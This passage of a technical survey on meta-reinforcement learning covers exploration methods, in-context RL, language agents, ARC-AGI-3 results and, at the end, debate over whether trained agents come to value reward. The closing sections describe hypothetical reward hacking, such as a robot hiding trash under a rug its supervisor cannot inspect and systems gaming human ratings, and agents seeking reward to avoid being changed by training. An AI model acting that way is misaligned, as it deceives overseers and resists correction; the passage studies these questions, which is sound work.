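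The two-armed example meets both conditions. An untrained agent that pulls each arm half the time, whatever it has seen, earns an average of 0.45 per pull. Its expected return over the trial is $0.3 + 9 \times 0.45 = 4.35$ if its first pull is risky and 4.65 if it is safe, so the first updates favour the safe arm. Suppose the agent later learns to pick the better arm with probability $p$ on each pull after trying the risky one. Its expected return is then $1.92 + 4.86p$. This exceeds the 6.00 from always playing safe only if $p$ is above 0.84. If the agent stops trying the risky arm before it becomes that reliable, it no longer gets the experience it needs to improve. Whether this happens depends on how quickly it learns to respond to what it finds.

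Norman and Clune found that RL$^2$ usually falls into the trap in a larger bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. One arm always gives 0.5, and the others have average payoffs drawn from a bell curve centred on 0. In four of five training runs, RL$^2$ learned to pull the sure arm every time and earned 50. When the sure arm gave 0 instead, its average total over the five runs rose from 56.1 to 117.9, even though the change only took reward away. RL$^2$ could therefore learn to explore and exploit these arms, but the sure reward usually stopped it from learning to.

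### Two policies that combine after training

First-Explore avoids the trap by training an explore policy and an exploit policy. In each round of a training trial, the explore policy plays one episode. The exploit policy then takes the record of all exploration so far as input and plays an episode. If the exploit episode's return equals or beats the best exploit return so far in the trial, training makes the exploit policy's actions more likely. If it beats the previous best, training also makes the actions in the preceding exploration episode more likely. The explore policy's own rewards do not count, so it is not penalized for forgoing a sure 0.5.

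After training, Norman and Clune test how many episodes of exploration give the highest total reward when the exploit policy plays the rest, and they use that number in every new task. First-Explore removes only the immediate loss of reward that would teach the agent to stop exploring. It does not fully remove the coupling problem because, unlike DREAM, it still scores exploration by what the agent manages to do with it.

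Two further domains test the method on harder problems. Treasure Rooms is a 9-by-9 grid with eight hidden objects, whose values lie between −4 and 2. The first visit to an object gives −1 on average. One object in three is good, with an average value of 1, so each later episode in which the agent can revisit the object adds a third to its expected return. Visiting a new object is worthwhile only if more than three episodes remain. Ray Maze has three visible spots, each with a 30% chance of giving 1 and otherwise giving −1, and the agent has to steer through a maze using 15 distance readings. Perfect play earns at most 0.64 on average over its four episodes.

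The table gives average total rewards. HyperX is an extension of VariBAD that adds bonuses for exploration.

| Domain | First-Explore | RL$^2$ | VariBAD | HyperX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, sure arm gives 0.5 | 127.7 | 56.1 | not reported | not reported |
| Bandit, sure arm gives 0 | 128.4 | 117.9 | not reported | not reported |
| Treasure Rooms, values −4 to 2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Treasure Rooms, values 0 to 2 | 11.1 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
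| Ray Maze | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

In Ray Maze, RL$^2$ and VariBAD learned to turn on the spot without visiting anything. On the bandit with a guaranteed reward of 0.5, First-Explore also beat Thompson sampling, which scored 123.3.

First-Explore leads even where exploring doesn't sacrifice reward, so part of its advantage must come from something else, such as its transformer or its training method. The best evidence for the trap is therefore how much RL$^2$ improves when the sure arm gives 0. The two versions of Treasure Rooms are harder to compare, because values between 0 and 2 also make more reward available. But RL$^2$ and VariBAD rarely move in the version with losses and move steadily in the one without, which also supports the trap explanation.

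Norman and Clune warn that because the explore policy ignores its own losses, a robot cook might endanger people or damage the kitchen while trying a new recipe. The policy also learns to help only the next exploit episode, so it may miss a plan in which one exploration episode prepares for another. They do not claim that training is efficient. First-Explore took up to 75 hours on one graphics processor, while the other agents in Treasure Rooms and Ray Maze were stopped after 10 hours because they were no longer improving.

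### Sparse reward within a task and during training

If rewards are sparse in a new task, the agent has to search before it can learn much from them. If they are also sparse during meta-training, the outer loop may never have a successful search to reinforce. Packer, Abbeel and Gonzalez (2021) point out in *Hindsight Task Relabelling* that earlier work on sparse rewards often avoided this second difficulty. PEARL, for example, was meta-trained with a dense reward based on the distance to the goal. Designing such a reward can be laborious and error-prone.

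In *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues (2020) distinguish task-exploration, the search within a new task, from meta-exploration, the search during training for a good way to explore. In their example, a treasure lies hidden in tall grass around a mountain. The agent can search the grass, or it can climb the mountain, see the treasure and walk straight to it. Climbing is worse at first but better overall, and the agent has to learn to remember what it saw from the top. An agent that never tries climbing during training will not discover this strategy. Low returns during meta-exploration do not matter in themselves, because only the trained agent's return counts.

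### Bonuses for new beliefs

HyperX, the method that Zintgraf and colleagues propose, adds two bonuses to VariBAD's reward during training. One is for reaching a new combination of state and belief, $s^+ = (s, b)$:

$$r^{\text{hyper}}(s^+) = \lVert f(s^+) - g(s^+) \rVert^2.$$

Here, $g$ is a network with fixed random weights, and $f$ is a network that learns to predict the output of $g$ for the combinations the agent has visited. The error is small for familiar combinations and large for new ones. Early in training, however, the beliefs contain little information about the task, so the other bonus is the error of VariBAD's decoder in predicting the current state and reward. This bonus sends the agent to places where the belief model needs more data. The weight of both bonuses decreases during training, so the finished agent maximises only the real reward.

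A grid world with three rooms illustrates why novelty should depend on the belief. A goal worth 1 in the middle room unlocks a goal worth 10 in an outer room. That goal unlocks one worth 100 back in the middle room. VariBAD learned to stay at the first goal. With a bonus for new locations, it reached the second and stayed there, because it had already explored the middle room. HyperX also found the third, because reaching the second goal changes the agent's belief and so makes the middle room count as new again.

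A running task separates exploration from inference more clearly. A simulated robot has to find out whether to run forwards or backwards, but the reward for running begins only at a distance of 5 from the start. The best strategy is to run that far in one direction and turn round if it is the wrong one. The table gives the average returns after training.

| Agent | Average return |
|---|---|
| VariBAD | −1.1 |
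| RL$^2$ | −0.7 |
| PEARL | −0.1 |
| HyperX | 819.6 |
| HyperX with only the bonus for new combinations | 462 |
| HyperX with only the bonus for prediction errors | −0.7 |
| Exact belief, no bonus | −3.0 |
| Exact belief, bonus for new locations | 639 |
| Exact belief, bonus for new combinations | 824 |

Even the agent with the exact belief fails without a bonus. It updates that belief correctly as soon as it sees an informative reward, but it rarely gets far enough during training to see one, so perfect inference does not remove the need to explore.

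Zintgraf and colleagues argue that DREAM can fail in the same way. Its exploitation policy is given the task number but must still come across a reward during training, or $z$ will have nothing useful to encode. They make the same argument about MetaCURE, which rewards an agent for gaining information about its task. With MetaCURE's bonus alone, VariBAD earned −0.3 on the running task, because the agent went only as far as the edge of the unrewarded zone. Adding the bonus for new combinations raised this to 811.

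HyperX needs a belief that it can compare across steps. Its bonuses are not always necessary, since VariBAD solved two sparse-reward benchmarks from earlier work without them. The bonuses also do not remove the trap that Norman and Clune describe, because exploration can still lower the real reward, which becomes dominant as the bonuses fade. In Treasure Rooms, training HyperX ten times as long did not help. First-Explore did better there and in Ray Maze, but Norman and Clune did not test it on the simulated robots where HyperX did well. *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still compares its newer method with HyperX, MetaCURE and VariBAD.

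### Turning failed searches into successful ones

Packer and colleagues add rewards to the training data by relabelling recorded attempts with a different task. Suppose an agent looks for a goal on a semicircle, walks to the wrong point and receives no reward. The training program relabels the attempt as if the goal had been at that point and recalculates the rewards. The agent can then learn from the attempt as an example of a successful search, even if it has never found a real goal.

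An older technique, hindsight experience replay, relabels past steps with invented goals for agents that know their goal, and it can choose a different goal for each step in a batch. In meta-RL, the encoder has to infer a single task from many steps, which it can't do if the steps have different goals. Packer and colleagues therefore take all the steps in a batch from one episode and give them the same invented goal.

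They added this method to PEARL and tested it with a moving point, a wheeled robot and a four-legged robot. With sparse rewards throughout training, ordinary PEARL did not learn a useful way to search in the time available. With relabelling, it did about as well on new goals as a version trained with dense rewards.

The invented tasks also change the agent's prior. Early in training the agent does not get far, so the invented goals are close to the starting point, and an agent that trains mostly on them learns to search in the wrong places. On the moving-point task, the real goals were at a distance of 2.0, but when Packer and colleagues relabelled half the data or more, the average distance of the invented goals settled at 0.5. Relabelling only 10% or 30% often worked best. The method also requires a rule to decide which task an episode would have solved. Such a rule is easy to write when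 the task is to reach a place, but if a robot has to fetch an object from a drawer, its first random movements probably do not solve any useful task.

### Learning the reward function itself

Zheng and colleagues store what the outer loop learns in a reward function instead of a policy. At the start of each trial, they create a new policy with random weights $\theta$. A recurrent network with weights $\eta$ reads the whole record of the trial and produces the rewards that train this policy. These are called intrinsic rewards, to distinguish them from the real rewards of the task. The two updates are

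$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J_\eta(\theta), \qquad \eta \leftarrow \eta + \beta \nabla_\eta\, \mathbb{E}\left[G^{\text{life}}\right].$$

$J_\eta$ is the policy's expected intrinsic return in an episode, and $G^{\text{life}}$ is the total discounted real reward over the trial. The outer loop therefore optimizes the intrinsic rewards so that they train a new policy to earn as much real reward as possible.

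In Empty Rooms, the learned function rewards visits to new places until the agent finds the goal, then rewards returning there. In a Random ABC trial where A was worth 0.2 and C 0.1, it first favoured A, then C, then A again, and it discouraged visits to B throughout. As in a standard agent, the policy has no memory of earlier episodes. The network that produces its training reward tracks which objects are valuable.

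In a variant where A and C swap values every 250 episodes, the network starts to penalise the current best choice a few episodes before the swap. The policy becomes more random and adapts faster after the swap.

This approach is slower than RL$^2$, which also performs better in the original grid worlds. RL$^2$ starts each trial with a policy already trained to move around, whereas a new policy has to learn this from scratch. But the learned reward function also works for agents with different actions. It still trained new policies well when Zheng and colleagues swapped the effects of the movement actions or added diagonal moves. RL$^2$ and MAML did poorly after the swap, because their trained policies depended on the original actions.

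Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, extend the idea from grid worlds to MetaWorld's simulated robot arm. They treat the reward network as an agent whose actions are the rewards it gives, and train it by ordinary reinforcement learning. They therefore don't need to calculate how each intrinsic reward changes the policy's weights, though the training signal may be noisier. The outer loop still uses dense rewards, so the method does not solve sparse reward during meta-training.

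In a new task, the reward network receives only sparse rewards, and a new policy has eight episodes to learn. When the task was to reach a point, close a door or press a button, policies trained on the network's rewards succeeded more often than those trained directly on dense rewards. Policies trained directly on sparse rewards made little or no progress. These test tasks differed from the training tasks only in details such as the position of the door. On ML10's five unfamiliar kinds of task, the learned rewards still improved the new policies, but the policies succeeded considerably less often than on the ten kinds used in training.

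## Adaptation across broad task spaces and in games with no stated goal

Agents meta-trained on ten kinds of robot task usually fail on other kinds. One remedy is to train on so many kinds of task that few new ones are completely unfamiliar. The agent then has to learn ways of experimenting that work in many tasks, because it cannot rely on a stored response to each one. It may also need more evidence to identify the task. If a trillion tasks are equally likely and look the same at first, this takes about 40 yes-or-no observations, compared with a single pull in the two-armed example. Training also gets harder, because most tasks drawn at random from a very wide range are too difficult or too easy to learn from.

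### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained an agent called AdA in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. Each task has a landscape with objects, a goal and a set of rules. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. The simulation can hide from the agent a whole rule, one of the objects in it, or the condition that triggers it.

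AdA receives a coded statement of its goal and gets a reward only when the goal is satisfied. It therefore has little to find out about the reward function. Its uncertainty is about the dynamics, such as which objects combine to make the one it needs. Its input at each step also includes a first-person image, its last action and its last reward. An episode lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and a training trial has one to six episodes of the same task. AdA's memory carries over between them. (Bauer and colleagues use "trial" and "episode" the other way round.)

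In one test task, some pairs of objects combine usefully and others lead to a dead end. With one or two episodes, AdA tries different combinations and sometimes gets stuck. With more episodes, it finds the right pair and takes a shorter route to collect it. After eight episodes, it scores almost as well as a copy that received further training on the test tasks.

Human players and AdA both attempted 30 hand-designed tasks from outside the training set. Both improved with practice, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as the humans' in the first few episodes. The comparison of absolute scores is less reliable, because the human players reported lag. People also solved a few tasks that AdA could not. One required using an object as a tool to move another, a situation that almost never occurs among XLand's $10^{40}$ tasks.

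### What AdA's adaptation depends on

Bauer and colleagues changed one part of the system at a time to see what mattered. A plain recurrent network, the design that RL$^2$ used in 2016, did not adapt in these tasks. When it could also look up its earlier internal states, it achieved most of the performance of AdA's transformer.

AdA also did far better when its training tasks were selected by either of two methods than when they were sampled uniformly. One method compares AdA with a policy that does nothing and keeps a task only if their scores suggest that AdA can learn from it. The other keeps an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret, the gap between the reward the agent gets and the most it could get. It measures regret in the last episode of a trial, so it favours tasks that remain difficult after AdA has had a chance to adapt. Both methods also change AdA's prior, since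 tasks at the edge of its ability come up more often in training than in XLand as a whole.

Larger transformers, longer memories and more training tasks all improved adaptation, but a transformer with 265 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million when trained from scratch. It overtook the smaller network only when it spent its first four billion training steps also learning to match a smaller, already trained teacher. When trained on up to six episodes per task, AdA stopped improving after about 13 episodes, but it kept improving for longer when trained on up to 24. Each comparison used a single random initialization of the weights, which Bauer and colleagues justify by the small differences they saw between repeated runs.

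### Imitating another agent's learning

AdA trained for 100 billion steps in the simulation. Other researchers avoid reinforcement learning in the outer loop by training a transformer on records of what other agents did. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, first run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on each of many tasks and save its entire learning history, from the first clumsy episodes to the last successful ones. A transformer then learns to predict each action in these histories by minimising

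$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\!\left(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\right),$$

where $h_{t-1}^{(n)}$ is the history of task $n$ so far, including rewards, and $o_t^{(n)}$ is the current observation. The recorded agent keeps getting better, so the transformer cannot predict its next actions accurately by copying its past ones. It has to predict a slightly improved policy. In a new task, the transformer fills its own input with its attempts and improves in the same way, with its weights fixed. This is in-context reinforcement learning.

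Two controls support this explanation. A transformer trained only on expert play, which contains no improvement, failed to learn in most new tasks. The input also had to be long enough to show the improvement. In a dark room with a hidden key and door, the transformer needed two to four episodes of history to become nearly optimal. That room allows 6,561 combinations of key and door positions, and fewer than 2,000 of them appeared in training.

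Algorithm Distillation (AD) needed less experience than the algorithms it imitated, partly because those source algorithms ran many copies of an agent in parallel that all contributed to the same policy. The history of a single copy therefore shows faster progress than that copy's own experience could have produced. AD also learned faster than a source with only one copy when Laskin and colleagues kept just every tenth episode of the source's history. The source algorithms reached slightly higher final returns than AD.

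One experiment tested AD on bandit tasks with a different reward distribution from the one used in training. Rewards were more likely to be under odd-numbered arms in 95% of training cases and under even-numbered arms in 95% of test cases. AD, trained on the histories of a standard bandit algorithm, did nearly as well as that algorithm in the test, while RL$^2$ did not adapt. RL$^2$ trains for high returns, so it had probably learned a bias toward odd arms. The standard algorithm has no such bias, and AD learned to try every arm by imitating it.

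### Predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, train the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) to predict the best action. Each training example contains a record $D$ of interactions in one task, a state $s$ and the best action $a^\star$ for that state. DPT minimises $-\log M_\theta(a^\star \mid s, D)$. In a new task, it starts with an empty record, samples actions from its own predictions and adds the results to the record.

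In the two-armed example, the risky arm is the best action in 30% of training tasks. DPT therefore learns to give the risky arm a probability of 0.3 when the record is empty or contains only safe pulls. If it samples from its predictions, it behaves exactly like Thompson sampling and earns 6.52 over ten pulls. If it always took the most probable action, it would never try the risky arm and would earn 6.00.

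Lee and colleagues prove that this holds in general for a transformer that fits its training distribution perfectly. In tasks with several steps, the proof covers a version of DPT that also receives its earlier actions in the episode, so that it keeps following the same sampled task. The version in the experiments only approximates this.

DPT gets its prior from the training tasks and its exploration from the labels. Like Thompson sampling, it would never pull the arm that turns on an informative light, but it can explore better than the agents that produced its training records. Lee and colleagues trained DPT on bandits whose arms share a hidden structure, using records from an algorithm that ignored the structure. DPT learned to use the structure and nearly matched an algorithm that was given it in advance. Neither DPT nor AD faces the coupling problem, because both learn by supervised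 prediction, which doesn't require exploration to lead to reward first.

The source of the records can still affect DPT. Actions normally cancel out of Bayes' rule, but they are evidence about the task if an expert who knew the task chose them. So when DPT was trained on records with many expert actions, it became more cautious and favoured arms that appeared often in the record.

### Records of mediocre play

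Both methods need demanding data, either complete learning histories or the best action in each training task. Lee and colleagues found that actions from an ordinary trained agent could replace the optimal labels with little loss, but someone still has to train such an agent for every task. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, start from records of policies that were never very good. Their transformer imitates the recorded actions, but each one counts in proportion to

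$$w = \exp\!\left(A(s,a)/\eta\right).$$

The advantage $A(s,a)$ is the return after action $a$ in state $s$ minus the average return of the recorded policy in that state. The setting $\eta$ determines how far the new policy may depart from the recorded one.

Suppose the recorded agent pulled each of the two arms half the time in the task where the risky arm gives a reward of 1. Its average reward was 0.8, so the advantage is 0.2 for the risky arm and −0.2 for the safe one. The reweighted policy chooses the risky arm 60% of the time with $\eta = 1$ and 98% of the time with $\eta = 0.1$. Plain imitation would still choose it 50% of the time.

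The advantages are hard to estimate because the records do not show which ones come from the same task. Dong and colleagues train a second transformer to estimate the advantages from each record. Their agent matched Thompson sampling on bandits and, in many tests on navigation and robot control, did about as well as DPT without the labels DPT needs. The method can only promote actions that appear in the records, so gaps in the records also limit its policy.

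### Language agents that learn from failed attempts

A language agent is a large language model that acts by writing commands and reading the results. Ordinary reinforcement learning usually trains it on separate attempts, each of which has to succeed by itself. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, train the agent on up to three consecutive attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to try next. The next attempt starts from the same position, with the earlier attempts and reflections in the model's input. The model's weights stay fixed throughout each series of attempts.

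Their method, LaMer, gives an action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ credit for

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}.$$

Here, $g_t^{(n)}$ is the discounted reward in the rest of the current attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the return from a later attempt, and $N$ is the number of attempts. An early action can therefore earn credit for information that leads to a later success, and the factor $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ sets how much credit it earns.

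In a simple example, an agent can either guess, with a 50% chance of success each time, or spend the first attempt exploring and then succeed for certain. A success gives a return of 1 and ends the trial. With $\gamma_{\text{traj}} = 0.6$, guessing is worth about 0.70 and exploring 0.60. With $\gamma_{\text{traj}} = 0.9$, guessing is worth 0.83 and exploring 0.90. In the experiments, 0.9 worked better for the game MineSweeper, where the player has to uncover hidden cells, and 0.6 for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and for Webshop, a simulated online shop.

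Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with LaMer and with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same number of attempts per update for both. The success rates below are for the best ordinary method, GiGPO, and for LaMer.

| Environment | First attempt, ordinary RL | First attempt, LaMer | Within three attempts, ordinary RL | Within three attempts, LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
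| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

LaMer gains 12 to 19 percentage points within three attempts but does worse than the ordinary agent on the first attempt in two of the three environments, so the ordinary agent is the better choice there when only one attempt is possible. Reflection adds little without training. The untrained model, prompted to reflect in a similar way, solved at most 12.1% of tasks in any environment within three attempts. LaMer also took about twice as long to train, because attempts that build on each other cannot run in parallel.

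The reflections were more useful than the full record of earlier attempts. When Jiang and colleagues kept only the reflections in the model's input, success on MineSweeper rose from 74.4% to 80.5%; with only the record, it was 69.5%. A short summary may be easier to act on, much as an agent can act on a belief instead of a long history.

LaMer also did better than the ordinary agent on unfamiliar tasks. Both agents trained on chores such as heating or cleaning an object in ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent controls through text. They were then tested on two kinds of chores they had not trained on. LaMer succeeded 81.0% of the time on chores that involved cooling an object, and the ordinary agent 58.1%. On chores with two objects, LaMer succeeded 50.2% of the time and the ordinary agent 36.0%.

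### ARC-AGI-3

AdA receives its goal, and a shopping agent reads what it should buy, but the games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, don't state a goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes them as abstract, turn-based games without explicit instructions. The player has to act to learn the dynamics (what the controls do) and, from sparse rewards, the reward function (which states count as success). People can solve all the games.

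*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reports that frontier models scored under 1% at the benchmark's launch. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored only 0.43% and 0.18%, according to *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100% on these setups in November, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

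The two setups differ in what the model can carry from one step to the next. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only what it chooses to write in its notes. The adapted setup, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

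This difference mattered more for GPT-6 Astra than the amount of reasoning it did. At its lowest reasoning setting above zero, it scored 17.5% on the standard setup and 98.0% on the adapted one. The Decoder reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after each action. An agent that infers its task also has to store its conclusions, so a low score on the standard setup may reflect poor note-taking as well as poor inference.

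GPT-6 Astra's notes contain explicit models of the games. ARC Prize found that it invented a compact notation for object positions, the effects of controls, and multi-step plans. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver, extended it to handle guards and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. These records are better evidence that it was inferring the rules than a high score alone would be.

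GPT-6 Astra also learned from less experience than people did. On 96% of levels, it used fewer actions with the adapted setup than the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games it could solve. The games are simpler than most real problems, since their rules and goals are fixed and nothing in them happens at random.

A good score on new games is not enough to tell how a model came to adapt. Hoppmann and Scholz note that large models increasingly show abilities that researchers used to produce through special training, and that without precise measures it is hard to tell whether these abilities amount to genuine meta-learning. The score is also not enough to tell whether language models use the reward values in their input.

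### When the task changes midway

An agent can treat the whole history of a trial as evidence about one task only if the task stays the same. Run and Ding (2026) point out in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* that old observations may mislead the agent after a change, and may become useful again if the earlier conditions return. The agent then has to infer both its current task and which parts of its history still apply.

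The noisy version of the two-armed example, with payout rates of 90% and 20%, shows how more experience can slow adaptation. If the agent assumes that its task never changes, then after five payouts in a row it needs four misses in a row to consider the other task more likely. After 20 payouts, it needs 15. If the agent instead allows a 5% chance before each pull that one task has turned into the other, two misses in a row are always enough, but an unlucky pair of misses can also make it abandon a good arm.

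A meta-trained agent could learn to make this allowance if its training tasks changed midway. But each history used to train AD or DPT comes from one fixed task, so the training data contain no examples of evidence going out of date. Run and Ding argue that the usual tests, average return and success on new tasks, do not show whether an agent can cope with change. They recommend measuring how fast it recovers after a change, how much outdated examples mislead it, and whether it reuses old experience when earlier conditions return. Their argument is based on a review of earlier work and does not establish how well the newest models would do on these tests.

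### Adapting in context or in weights

Deployed agents can also keep learning by changing their weights. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 109 tasks in four environments: a code repository, a set of apps, a simulated laboratory and a financial database. The tasks within each environment share features that an agent can learn, such as how the database is organised. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, worked through each environment's tasks in sequence, and the study counted only the attempts it made at each task before adapting to that task.

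The agent adapted in context by keeping records of earlier attempts in its input. It adapted its weights with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts. The table gives the success rates for one way of choosing records, which kept only successful attempts and stopped when the space was full.

| Adaptation | Code | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
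|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Weights only | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Context only | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Both | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Context gave the larger gain, and adding GRPO raised the average for all four ways of choosing records that Mirtaheri and colleagues tried. For the combination in the table, the extra gain is 2.2 points, which is small relative to standard errors of about one point on each average. The type of weight update also matters. SDPO, which trains the model to imitate the predictions it makes after seeing a successful attempt or feedback, lowered the average to 27.1% when used alone.

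The agent's behaviour suggests why the two approaches can complement each other. With earlier attempts in its input, the agent spent fewer steps looking up code and documentation, presumably because it could reuse what it had found. But it began to skip checks that each new task required. In the database environment, it increasingly submitted answers without first running a query. When Mirtaheri and colleagues added GRPO, the agent gradually went back to querying the database, and in the other environments it still made few repeated look-ups.

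The sequences were short, with 21 to 44 tasks each. In the longest one, the database sequence, weight updates alone did slightly better than the context method in the table. Weight updates might therefore matter more for agents that stay in one environment for hundreds of tasks, where old and new experience must share limited space in the input.

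## Reward as a training signal, as an observation and as a goal

Training uses reward to update an agent's weights, and an agent that adapts in context also observes past rewards in its input. Neither use implies that the agent has reward as its goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) argued that deep reinforcement learning will probably not produce agents whose main goal is reward. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, replied that meta-RL is a counterexample, because a network can learn to pursue reward even if the algorithm that trained it does not.

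### Four relations to reward

An agent can be shaped by reward, condition its actions on reward, predict reward, or value reward for its own sake.

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped by reward | Training used reward to change the agent's weights | The policy without memory that always pulls the safe arm |
| Conditions on reward | The agent's actions depend on reward values in its input | An RL$^2$ agent that leaves the risky arm after a 0 |
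| Predicts reward | Part of the network represents how much reward will follow | VariBAD's decoder |
| Values reward | The agent prefers reward to whatever reward normally accompanies | A robot that would rather raise its own score than do its job |

Training an agent with reward does not by itself make it value reward. The policy that always pulls the safe arm learned to do so through reward. But its input contains no reward values, so it would keep pulling that arm if the payouts stopped.

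An agent that conditions on reward may be using it as evidence about something else. A driver who stops for petrol when the gauge is low uses the gauge to keep fuel in the tank, and would gain nothing from a needle stuck on full. Wang and colleagues built a bandit in which one arm's reward is useful mainly as information about the other arms. One of the first ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the others give 1. The eleventh arm gives a tenth of the best arm's number, so a reward of 0.2 means that arm 2 is the best. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm first, although it gives only 0.55 on average and any other arm would have given 1.4, and then pulled the best arm for the remaining four pulls. This earns 20.55 on average, compared with 11 for trying the ten arms one by one. A first reward of 0.9 is hardly better for this agent than one of 0.2, since either identifies the best arm.

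An agent can also predict reward without valuing it. VariBAD's decoder predicts rewards during training, but the trained agent works without it. Many policy-gradient methods also train a critic, whose predictions of the return help compute the updates but are not used to choose actions. Even when a prediction influences actions, the agent may be using it to pursue another goal, just as a driver can learn from a fuel gauge, watch it and predict its next reading while wanting only fuel.

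Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without task completion over task completion without reward. For example, such an agent, if rewarded for eating pizza, would choose getting the reward without the pizza over eating the pizza without the reward. The definition only concerns the agent's choices, so an agent can satisfy it without explicitly representing reward or searching for it. It also includes agents that seek reward only as a means, for example to prevent training from changing them. Turner's main claim is the narrower one that agents will not come to "intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal".

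### Turner's argument

The argument begins with what reward does in training. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, changes the weights in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; G(\tau)\right].$$

The return $G(\tau)$ only scales the weight update. The update makes actions that preceded a high return more likely, regardless of what in the network produced them. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" sounds like something an agent must enjoy.

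Turner's next premise is that updates mostly strengthen what the network is already doing. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. The network is probably processing trash and bins at that moment, so the update strengthens rules such as "if there is trash in the centre of view, grab it". A network would most directly become a reward optimizer if it already acted because it expected reward, and training then reinforced that. Turner questions whether an early agent would act this way. Nobody expects a robot trained in a blue room to start pursuing blue walls, even though they too are present at every success.

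Training selects agents for high reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for everything that reliably accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training cannot distinguish seeking reward from seeking the goal or seeking red things. Similarly, evolution selected people for genetic fitness, but most people do not aim for it.

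Turner's argument then assumes that a more capable robot, one that understands the button, can predict that pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and lead the robot to put away less trash. A robot that already cares about trash therefore has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner thinks the same reasoning applies to most goals, and uses it to explain why people who care about their dogs do not usually seek direct stimulation of their reward circuits.

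Finally, Turner considers theorems which guarantee that some algorithms converge to the policy with the highest reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of neighbouring states, so a huge reward anywhere eventually affects the value of every state that leads to it. If such a guarantee held for people, they would travel across the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. Turner concludes that the theorems do not apply to real agents, which cannot try everything because some actions would destroy them.

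Turner's conclusion is about what is likely. He expects generally intelligent agents to have some weaker, secondary values related to reward, and grants that most people would probably choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. He does not deny that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as maximizing expected reward, would pursue reward, but he sees no reason to think that real training produces anything like AIXI.

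Turner's essay contains two qualifications that matter for meta-RL. First, if an agent trains on very varied tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, each task strengthens its own specialised skills only occasionally, while reasoning about reward could be useful in all of them. Turner allows that many tasks may therefore reinforce such reasoning, though training would select equally for doing the rewarded activities. Second, a note he added in September 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, including REINFORCE and the widely used PPO.

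### Whether training favours predicting the reward

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the discussion of Turner's essay that an agent with a good understanding of the world will do better by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should therefore favour the reward-predicting policy over time. Suppose the trash robot's supervisor cannot see under the rug, and in 2% of rooms hiding the trash there is quicker than taking it to the bin. A robot that predicts the supervisor's judgement gets slightly more reward than one that always uses the bin, and these differences add up over many training episodes. Lukas Finnveden made the same point about systems trained on human ratings, which can almost always get slightly higher ratings by working out what the rater will like.

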